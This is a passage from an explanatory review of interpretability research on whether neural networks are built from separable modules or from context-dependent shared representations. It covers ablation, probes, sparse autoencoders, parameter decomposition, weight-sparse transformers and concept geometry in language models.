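# Modularity versus context-dependent geometry in the internal representations of neural networks

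## What it means for a network to be modular or context-dependent

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable weights. A training algorithm runs examples through the network and changes the weights slightly each time, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody assigns a job to any part of the network during training, so researchers have to work out its internal organisation afterwards. One question is whether a trained network handles different inputs with separable parts or with one shared internal representation whose arrangement shifts with context. Context is whatever accompanies an item and may change how the network processes it, such as a task cue, earlier text or earlier turns of a conversation. For example, "bank" means something different beside "river" than beside "loan", and a network could process the two meanings with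 two mechanisms or with a single one that responds to the surrounding words.

Whether a network is modular or context-dependent matters to engineers, because faults in a modular system are easier to find and repair. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) adds that designers can extend such a system without disrupting what already works. Neuroscientists have long asked the same question about the brain, and they supplied the standard test for a module.

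### Units, directions and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, called the layer's activations. The representation of an input at a layer is the whole vector of activations the network computes for it there, and a unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of that vector. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

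A vector of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so it can be described geometrically. A direction is a weighted combination of units, and a subspace is the space that several directions span. Representational geometry consists of the distances and angles between the representations of many inputs, and the shapes they form together.

Most of the evidence on language models concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their results back into it. An attention head moves information between positions: it compares a query vector at the current token with key vectors at the available positions, turns the matches into weights, and adds in a weighted mix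 of what those positions hold. An MLP block works on each position separately. It projects the vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to every unit there, and projects the result back. If one leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation, the stream h after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (outputs of the attention heads in layer ℓ) + (output of the MLP block in layer ℓ).

Everything enters the residual stream by addition, so one vector can hold many messages at once. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so two heads can write to disjoint subspaces and never interact. The paper also points out that rotating the entire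 stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no single coordinate of the stream has special status. In the hidden layer of an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. Asking what a single unit does is therefore sensible inside an MLP block but rather arbitrary in the residual stream.

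Even in a privileged basis, many units respond to several variables or tasks, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For instance, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When two are active at that strength, each reads as 0.5. This works well if features seldom occur together. Each unit then helps represent several features. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because units can respond to unrelated concepts even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

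### Probes, ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's representations. The researcher collects representations of labelled inputs, fits the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, since later layers may ignore it. The classifier may also pick up something correlated with the property, as a word's frequency is with its part of speech. A flexible enough probe can even compute the property itself. To guard against this, the researcher can use a control task, training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the real one. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form too complicated for the probe.

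To learn about use, researchers intervene. Ablation removes a part, by setting its activity to zero or to its average, to see what the network can no longer do. The part can be a unit, a component or a direction. To remove a direction w from a representation h, one subtracts the portion of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

A third option is to fill the gap with activity recorded from an altered version of the same problem. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tried all three replacements on neurons in language models and got similar results, though this need not hold elsewhere. Researchers can also intervene on many components, or on the connections between them, to trace a circuit, a small subset of the network's components and connections that is causally responsible for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues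 estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, so 20 to 40 per cent usually comes from outside the circuit.

If performance drops after an ablation, the network was relying on the ablated part in some way, but stable performance is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because another part may do the same work. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), attention heads are both specialised and massively redundant, and pruning guided by ablation can remove most of them while keeping performance within acceptable bounds. A head that has little effect when removed alone may matter a great deal once its substitutes are gone.

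Steering adds a direction to a network's activations to change its behaviour. A common method takes the average representation of prompts the model refuses, subtracts the average for prompts it answers, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activations in later runs. If the model then refuses more often, the direction has causal influence over refusal. But the added vector may work through a mechanism the network does not normally use, and a direction that works on one kind of prompt may fail on another.

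A probe needs labelled inputs, the steering recipe above needs prompts sorted by the model's behaviour, and ablation needs a part chosen beforehand. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for meaningful directions without any labels, by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

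where the columns of D are the dictionary entries and z holds the strength of each. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Many of the resulting features are easier to interpret than single neurons, but they depend on how the researcher trained the autoencoder. Often fewer than half of them reappear when training starts from another random seed, Barez and colleagues report. A larger dictionary can also split one feature into several, so that a single "bank" feature becomes "investment bank" and "river bank". This bears directly on context. Whether a network seems to have one feature for a word or a separate one for each setting may depend on the size of the dictionary.

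### Double dissociation as the test for a module

An older definition of modularity, based on wiring, treats a module as a group of units with dense connections to each other and few to units outside the group. The usual score compares the number of connections within groups with the number expected by chance. But wiring is an uncertain guide to function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) cites experiments in which even extremely sparse connections between groups did not guarantee that the groups did different things. The definition that matters for trained networks is functional, and it treats a module as a part that serves one function and can be removed without harming other functions. The part may be a set of units, a subspace or a piece of the weights.

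The test for modularity comes from the study of brain damage. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber considered patients with temporal lobe injuries who had trouble telling things apart by sight. He argued that even if they could still tell things apart by touch, this would not show that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular. His reason, as Davies (2010) explains in *Double Dissociation*, was that visual discrimination may simply be more fragile and fail first after any injury of that kind. Teuber therefore asked for another patient, with damage elsewhere, who had lost touch discrimination but kept visual discrimination. Fragility cannot explain both patients. This pattern, in which removing part A harms function A but not B and removing part B harms function B but not A, is called a double dissociation.

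Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof". Davies argues instead that the step from a double dissociation to separate modules is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation could overturn it, and several rival explanations exist.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes how a single pool of units can produce an apparent double dissociation, which neuropsychologists call a resource artefact. Suppose two tasks share the pool but decline at different rates as it shrinks. After mild damage, one patient scores 90 per cent on task 1 and 50 on task 2. After severe damage, another scores 10 and 40. Each patient is better at a different task, but the mildly damaged patient outperforms the other on both. In a convincing double dissociation, each patient outperforms the other on one task.

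Chance can also produce an apparent double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) built a network with a single mechanism and found apparent double dissociations in it, which they attributed to the tails of a normal distribution. If researchers damage a network often enough, some injuries will happen to hurt one task more and some the other. Researchers who work on artificial networks have an advantage over neurologists here, because they can damage identical copies of one network as often as they like and choose in advance which part to remove.

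The network in Plaut (1995), *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, is a harder case. *Commentary on Thomas* recounts that Plaut trained it to map the spelling of words to their meanings, using feed-forward connections, which run one way from input to output, and recurrent connections, which feed activity back. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, and so made better use of the recurrent connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more, though the network had no module for either kind of word. Bullinaria regards the disagreement as largely one of terminology. This seems partly right, because the two sets of connections did play different roles, but neither set was dedicated to abstract or concrete words. A double dissociation can be good evidence that two tasks rely more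 on different parts of a network without showing what those parts do.

### Specialised units, separable computations, different parts for different inputs

Discussions of modularity often conflate three claims: that individual units are specialised, that computations are separable, and that the network uses different parts for different inputs. Each claim can be true without the others.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that a computation can be modular even if no unit is specialised. Two functions can occupy separate subspaces while every unit contributes to both functions. Removing one subspace would then harm one function and spare the other. Mixed selectivity is therefore not evidence against modules of this kind.

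Even if a network's computations are separable, different inputs may not use different parts of it. For example, if a language model kept grammar in one subspace and meaning in another, every sentence would use both subspaces because every sentence has both grammar and meaning, even if ablation could disable one without affecting the other.

A network can also store information in separate subspaces but update it with shared circuits. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports on transformers trained on artificial sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. The models represented the factors in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream. But the attention circuits that updated the factors did not have to be separate, because the task fixed only the combined contribution of all the heads.

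### A network with two cues

A very small network shows how these ideas fit together. It receives two numbers, s1 and s2, each between 0 and 1, and a cue c that determines which of them it should output. It has two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(s1 − [c=2])

h2 = ReLU(s2 − [c=1])

Each bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The output is h1 + h2. Under cue 1, nothing is subtracted from s1, so h1 equals s1. The second unit computes s2 − 1, which is never positive, so the ReLU sets h2 to 0. Under cue 2, h1 is 0 and h2 equals s2. With s1 = 0.8 and s2 = 0.3, the network behaves as follows.

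| Cue | Hidden vector (h1, h2) | Output | Output with h1 set to zero | Output with h2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Removing h1 harms performance only on inputs with cue 1, and removing h2 harms performance only on inputs with cue 2, which is a perfect double dissociation. The units are also specialised, the computations are separable, and inputs with different cues use different parts of the network, so the network is modular by all of these standards.

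The network's representation also depends on context. A probe trained under cue 1 to read s1 from h1 is always correct under that cue, but under cue 2 it returns 0 whatever the value of s1. Distances between hidden vectors change too. Suppose two inputs both have s1 = 0.8, but one has s2 = 0.3 and the other has s2 = 0.9. Under cue 1 both have the hidden vector (0.8, 0), so the distance between them is zero. Under cue 2 their vectors are (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.9), which are 0.6 apart. Modularity and context-dependent geometry are therefore not simple opposites, and evidence for one does not automatically count against the other.

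The probe fails under cue 2 because the hidden layer no longer contains s1 in any form. A different network might still encode s1 under cue 2, but along a new direction. A probe trained under cue 1 would also fail there, but a new probe trained under cue 2 would succeed. Comparing the two probes is therefore necessary to determine whether the information was lost or is now encoded along a different direction.

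The other tools can mislead even in a network this simple. Suppose a researcher ablates h1 by setting it to its average instead of to zero. If s1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the two cues are equally common, that average is 0.25. Under cue 1 the output is then always 0.25, with an average error of about 0.31. Under cue 2 the output is s2 + 0.25, so the error is always 0.25. Setting h1 to zero gave average errors of 0.5 and 0, so the choice of replacement value has almost erased a perfect dissociation. Using a separate average for each cue would restore it.

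Steering has a similar problem here. Adding 0.2 to h1 raises the output by 0.2 under both cues, although h1 normally contributes nothing under cue 2. The intervention shows effects the unit can have on the output, including ones it doesn't have in ordinary operation.

Lange and colleagues found a related ambiguity in trained networks. They grouped the units of small feedforward networks in two ways, by what drives the units (upstream) and by how the units affect the output (downstream), and the two groupings rarely agreed. In the two-cue network, an upstream measure of input sensitivity separates h1 and h2 because they respond to different inputs, while a downstream measure of output sensitivity groups them together because they feed the output with the same weight. A count of modules is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of similarity was used to group the units.

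### Three positions

In the modular view, a trained network consists largely of parts with separate functions, and different tasks engage different parts. In the view that stresses context-dependent geometry, many tasks share one representation, and context changes the distances, angles and directions within it. In a third view, a network has reusable parts, and context determines which of them work together on a given input.

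The modular and context-dependent views differ on five questions. Should researchers look for modules among neurons, or among subspaces that can't be identified from any single neuron? Do different tasks use different circuits, or the same circuits in different states? What do sub-networks come to specialise in when designers build the division in, as in a mixture of experts, where a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks? Does a direction found by a probe or steering experiment in one context keep its meaning in another? Which training conditions lead a network to develop modules?

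## The case that networks are made of separable parts

The case for modularity rests on three premises. The first is that on any one input, much of a network has no effect on the output, as with h2 in the two-cue network under cue 1. In a large network, this can happen because the current activations are zero along the directions a weight matrix reads from, or because a ReLU sets a unit to zero.

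The second premise is that the parts that matter on one input also matter on others. For example, if the same few weights matter whenever a text contains an unclosed bracket, they are a good candidate for the mechanism that closes brackets. Without this kind of reuse, every sentence would need its own unrelated set of weights, and no set would count as a mechanism.

The third premise is that removing such a part harms the behaviours that rely on it and leaves the others intact. If all three premises hold, researchers can study a network one part at a time and combine the results into an account of the whole. The parts need not be neurons or attention heads, and most recent evidence suggests they aren't.

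### Early circuits and clusters

Some of the first evidence came from a series of articles on circuits in image classifiers, which Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues began publishing in 2020. In one example, a unit that responds to cars gets its input from units that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. But researchers who pick out intelligible circuits by hand can't tell how much of a network consists of them.

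*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) took the opposite approach, ignoring what units respond to and looking only at the wiring of whole networks. It treats a network as a graph in which each connection has the absolute value of its weight. An algorithm divides the neurons into k clusters, and the score of the division is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

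W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the connections between cluster Xᵢ and the rest of the network. The cluster's volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the total weight of its neurons' connections, counting a connection twice if both ends are in the cluster. Dividing the n-cut by k therefore gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads outside it, and a lower share means a more clusterable network.

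The networks were small image classifiers, trained and then pruned until 90 per cent of their weights were gone. With four clusters, ten networks trained on pictures of clothing had an average n-cut of 1.88, so about 47 per cent of a typical cluster's connection weight led outside it. Randomly shuffling the weights within each layer raised this to about 50 per cent, and in untrained networks it was around 60 per cent. The difference from shuffling was small but reliable, since all ten networks were more clusterable than every one of their 320 shuffled versions. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". On a harder dataset of photographs, only one network in ten was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

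*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), which superseded this study, extended the comparison to large image classifiers that other researchers had trained. These were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things. They trained some networks to add the class numbers of two small images placed side by side, which requires processing each image separately. Other networks saw two images of the same class and only had to name that class. The networks that had to add were more clusterable than the others relative to their shuffled versions, as the hypothesis predicts, but not in absolute terms.

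The 2020 study tested whether the clusters did anything by disabling them one layer at a time and comparing the damage with the effect of disabling the same number of random neurons in that layer. Some clusters clearly mattered, but many were tiny or made little practical difference. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) added a measure of how unevenly the damage falls across image classes, which comes closer to the selective effects that the third premise requires. These studies established that training leaves some structure in the wiring, but they are now mostly of historical interest because they grouped whole neurons, and a neuron with mixed selectivity may belong to several mechanisms at once.

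### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in a network's weights, without assuming that the parts line up with neurons. A sparse autoencoder instead splits up activations, which are the results of the computation that the weights help carry out. Researchers introduced two versions of parameter decomposition in 2025, attribution-based (APD) and stochastic (SPD), and tried them mainly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a complete language model.

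The method begins by writing each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product of two vectors is a rank-one subcomponent. Given an activation vector x, subcomponent c computes the number v_c·x, multiplies u_c by it, and adds the result to the output, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

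A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. VPD therefore trains the subcomponents to meet four requirements. The first is that they be faithful to the parameters, meaning that they add up to the original weights. Including the remainder Δ guarantees this, and a penalty on the size of Δ keeps it from making up much of the sum.

The decomposition must also be minimal, meaning that as few subcomponents as possible matter on any one input. A second neural network takes in the language model's activations and assigns every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent at that token should not change the output. Training pushes these values down.

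Mechanistic faithfulness requires the important subcomponents to be enough to preserve the model's predictions, whatever the strength of the others. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a factor m, where g ≤ m ≤ 1 and g is the subcomponent's importance, and penalises any resulting change in the predictions. A subcomponent with importance 1 must stay at full strength, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1, independently of the rest.

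The final requirement is that each piece be simple, containing as little machinery as possible. Otherwise, the whole network could count as a single part. The rank-one form ensures some simplicity, and an extra penalty on subcomponents that frequently matter discourages the method from merging two unrelated mechanisms.

Mechanistic faithfulness is demanding because it covers removing any combination of the unimportant subcomponents, not just all of them together. Suppose two subcomponents cancel each other out. Removing only one would change the network's output, even though removing both would not, so VPD should count both as important.

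The condition also rules out a kind of spurious decomposition. If part of a network copies a two-dimensional vector, a sensible decomposition has two subcomponents, one for each axis. A spurious one could have a separate subcomponent for every direction in the training data, including 0 and 60 degrees, and mark only the matching one as important. On the input (1, 0), the 0-degree subcomponent alone gives the right answer, so the decomposition appears to need very little machinery. But if the 60-degree subcomponent is also on, it adds (0.25, 0.43), and the output becomes too long and points the wrong way. In the sensible decomposition, turning on the second axis's subcomponent adds nothing to the output for this input.

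No one can test every combination of partial removals in a real model. SPD samples them at random, which can miss rare but harmful combinations. VPD also samples at random, but it adds an optimiser that searches for the combination that damages the output most, then trains the decomposition to withstand it. If this works, explanations of different inputs can be combined, because the subcomponents needed for one sentence can run alongside those needed for another and the model will still behave correctly on both.

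### The parts of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on ordinary text and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP weight matrices into subcomponents. The decomposition allowed for 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent, had some causal importance at a given token.

How well these few subcomponents reproduce the model depends on what happens to the rest. The table gives the model's average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) with the remainder Δ left out. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

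| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some causal importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The first premise therefore holds only approximately. A fiftieth of the subcomponents accounts for much of what the model does, but with only those switched on, it predicts no better than it did after about an eighth of its training. The decomposition does worse in adversarial tests, which search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. After 20 search steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, where zero means the predictions are identical. After 160 steps it was 25, so some combinations still severely disrupt the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring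 complete robustness would be too strict, because an optimiser can exploit faint interference from parts that hardly matter. They still suspect that much greater robustness is achievable.

Larger sparse autoencoders tend to split features, but the number of parts that VPD finds seems to depend much less on how many the researcher allows for. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times the original number of available subcomponents, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 of them activated at least once per million tokens. When they ran the same comparison on transcoders, which imitate an MLP block with a larger set of sparse features, the number of active features grew roughly in line with the number available.

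The subcomponents in the attention layers do not correspond to attention heads. In the second layer, every subcomponent that forms queries or keys spans more than one head. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens, and removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention in every head that showed it. Someone studying one head at a time would find several "previous token heads" where there is largely one mechanism. This mechanism is separable but not specific to particular inputs, since both subcomponents matter on more than 96 per cent of tokens.

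Another query subcomponent in the same layer depends more on context. It activates on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is". It matches two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mostly for "there". Together, the three subcomponents detect this kind of phrase, mostly in one head and partly in another.

### How the model finds a pronoun

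In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", subcomponents in different layers work together to predict "her", which the model gives a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues again used adversarial ablations to search for the subcomponents needed for this prediction, and were left with 150. The two strongest influences on the output come from different pathways. In one, subcomponents in the first MLP block respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries information about femaleness forward to "lost". In the other, MLP subcomponents detect that "lost" is a verb and raise the probability of an object pronoun. Removing the last subcomponent of the femaleness pathway changed the model's top prediction to "his".

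When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the search without adversarial ablations, only six subcomponents remained. With everything else switched off, these six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. Under adversarial ablation of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six can't suppress other pathways that would predict something different. Even the circuit of 150 is incomplete, since the probability it gave "her" fell to 0.443 under the same kind of test. The researchers think the same problem affects much of the literature on circuits, because most methods switch off everything outside the circuit in one fixed way.

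The researchers then replaced the princess with a prince and "her" with "his". The new circuit had 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the original 150 at the same positions in the sentence. These included the pathway from the verb but not the one for femaleness. This supports the second premise, but the test is an easy one because the two sentences differ so little. It doesn't show how much the circuits for quite different tasks overlap.

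A bracket example is more informative about selective effects. In the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two MLP subcomponents lowered this to 0.046, and much of the probability moved to other closing symbols, such as ")". The model could still predict that something needed closing but had mostly lost the information about which symbol to use. However, this is only half of a double dissociation.

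If a subcomponent is a separate part, researchers should also be able to edit it by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that activates on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They kept the direction it reads from and replaced the direction it writes to, so that it strongly promoted the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

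For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the same weight matrix, to do the same job. In the text around emoticons, an adapter trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit, but it had more elsewhere. One trained on 947 examples did better in both places. They also say they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. The edit shows that at least one part of the network is separable enough to modify by hand, but not that most parts are.

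### Transformers trained with few connections

Another approach is to train a network so that its parts are easy to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages a model from spreading one concept over many coordinates.

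The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes, such as single neurons or single channels of an attention head, that could still perform it to a fixed standard. They froze all the other nodes at their average activity and measured the size of the remaining circuit by counting the nonzero weights connecting its nodes. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss.

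The circuit for closing strings has just 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the current position, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they are fairly but not completely isolated.

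Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuit was sufficient by freezing everything outside it, and the model could still do the task. They tested whether it was necessary by removing it and leaving the rest intact, and performance fell severely. Together these results are stronger evidence than either alone, but they don't establish that a circuit serves only its own task. The sufficiency test also freezes all the outside nodes at once, which gave a misleading result in the princess example. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: a stricter test would replace the supposedly irrelevant activity with any value it takes during normal operation, and in their early experiments this was much harder to pass.

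Understanding a circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. One model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should dilute this average, and the complete model did begin to close long nested lists as if they were flat. Dense models of similar ability made the same error.

Among models with the same total number of parameters, sparser ones have smaller circuits but predict text less well. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions.

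### Parallel pathways for addition

Evidence also comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model trained in the ordinary way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic found that it adds 36 and 59 using two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum, and the other computes its last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9. An estimate in the low nineties and a final digit of 5 together leave only 95 as the answer.

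These two pathways support the claim that computations are separable, but not the claim that different inputs use different parts, because a single sum uses both pathways. They also divide the work in a way people would not expect from the method taught in school, which is to add the units and carry the one.

The pathways come from an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. As *Circuit Tracing* explains, researchers build the graph from a replacement model, in which a type of transcoder stands in for the original MLP blocks. Bushnaq and colleagues object that such a replacement can differ in internal structure from the original network, and may perform computations that the original architecture couldn't. The two pathways could therefore look more distinct in the graph than they are in Claude. Gao and colleagues add that these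 graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do.

### Whether the modules come from the methods

VPD might find modules only because it is built on the assumption that they exist. Bushnaq and colleagues openly assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input, and write that otherwise networks "simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units". Since the training procedure rewards having few active subcomponents, a critic could say that it would divide any network into parts, whether or not the network is modular.

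But the results would show if the presupposition were wrong. VPD has to reproduce the original model's predictions. If every weight mattered on every input, VPD would either have to mark nearly all subcomponents as important or fail to reproduce those predictions. How well 205 subcomponents per token reproduce them is therefore an empirical result. Parameter decomposition has also recovered the correct mechanisms in toy models where researchers knew them in advance.

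This answers the simple form of the objection well, but it leaves open how modular the network is, because the number of active parts depends on how the researcher weighs sparsity against accuracy in training. More weight on sparsity gives fewer active parts and a worse reconstruction. Running VPD on a network designed to be as non-modular as possible would be a useful baseline. The failures under longer adversarial searches also suggest that the real boundaries between parts are less clean than the decomposition implies.

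A related objection to the evidence from weight-sparse transformers is that sparse training may create the modules that researchers then find. Gao and colleagues' comparison of sparse and dense models partly supports this objection. The dense models' circuits were 16 times as large, so if small circuits are a sign of modularity, dense models are much less modular, at least when researchers look for circuits among individual neurons and channels.

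Gao and colleagues reply that a dense model may use superposition to approximate a larger, untangled sparse network in fewer dimensions. Sparse training would then reveal an organisation that dense models also have in compressed form. The shared error on long lists fits this idea, though two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

Gao and colleagues also tested the idea more directly, by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Some success was to be expected, since training had forced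 the two models to correspond. They describe these results as preliminary.

Another way to answer the objection is to look for compact circuits in models already trained densely. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated a trained weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. This creates intermediate units, each with only a few connections on either side, which researchers can remove one at a time. In models with up to 27 billion parameters, replacing a single matrix this way gave circuits with fewer connections than transcoders or a variant of VPD did, at matched accuracy.

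Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and compared the result with a transformer they had trained to be sparse from the start. After they fine-tuned the nonzero weights, the two had almost identical losses, 3.44 and 3.45. The circuits from the converted GPT-2 passed the necessity test on all four tasks. The sparsely trained model's circuits were about equally good on two tasks, but on the other two, removing the circuit did almost no harm or even improved performance. The sparsely trained model left out Gao and colleagues' limit on the number of active units, so this counts only weakly against their results.

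Compact circuits can therefore be found without sparse training, but they are not directly visible in a dense model. When Yan and colleagues factored one of GPT-2's matrices exactly, without requiring the factors to be sparse, the circuits needed more connections. The compactness came from the sparsity constraint they imposed after training. The dense model's weights could meet this constraint with little loss of accuracy, at least when it was applied to one matrix at a time.

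## The case that context reshapes one shared representation

Parameter decomposition and circuit discovery both produce a list of parts. Researchers who stress geometry think this list leaves out something important, the representations that the parts act on. In their view, a concept has no fixed location in a language model, but its relations to other concepts stay the same. The representation of "party", for example, depends on the text before it, and later layers respond to the position it ends up in. These researchers therefore see moving a representation as one of the ways a network computes, and they think a list of parts with fixed meanings would miss it.

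There is good evidence that context moves representations in an organised way, but it is less clear how much networks rely on the resulting arrangements.

### Goodfire's research programme

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, set out a research programme based on geometry in *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026). Its researchers write that "geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks". They compare studying computation without representation to working out how a laptop sorts a list without knowing what bits are. Someone could make some progress this way but couldn't fully explain the sorting.

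Their main example is a network that predicts the next image in a simulation of a car in a valley. The network's representations of the car's position form a curved line, with nearby positions next to each other. When the researchers moved a representation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly along the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, as ordinary activation steering does, the image became garbled or the car jumped somewhere else.

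Goodfire's researchers also argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break such curves into pieces. In one language model, they found a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". An SAE needed 23 features to reconstruct it, and none of their automatically generated labels, such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", mentioned rhyme. An SAE also gives each feature the same direction in every context, which would be a mistake if, for example, a direction for factual accuracy reversed during a conversation.

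The car and rhyme examples show that the shape of a representation matters, but not that context changes that shape. A network could have curved representations and still be modular. Goodfire doesn't treat the two approaches as rivals, and published Bushnaq and colleagues' work on parameter decomposition in the same month.

### Measuring how context moves a concept

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured the effect of context directly. They treat a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context in which the word appears. A change of context is then a field of displacements, with one arrow per word. They put about 1,000 English words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and into five others that direct attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations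 or place in world knowledge. The displacement of word w in context τ is

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀),

where r is the representation at the word's own position and τ₀ is the neutral prompt.

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the arrows weren't parallel, as they would be if a context added the same vector to every word. The main axis of variation among the arrows' directions accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a typical arrow pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from the average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions.

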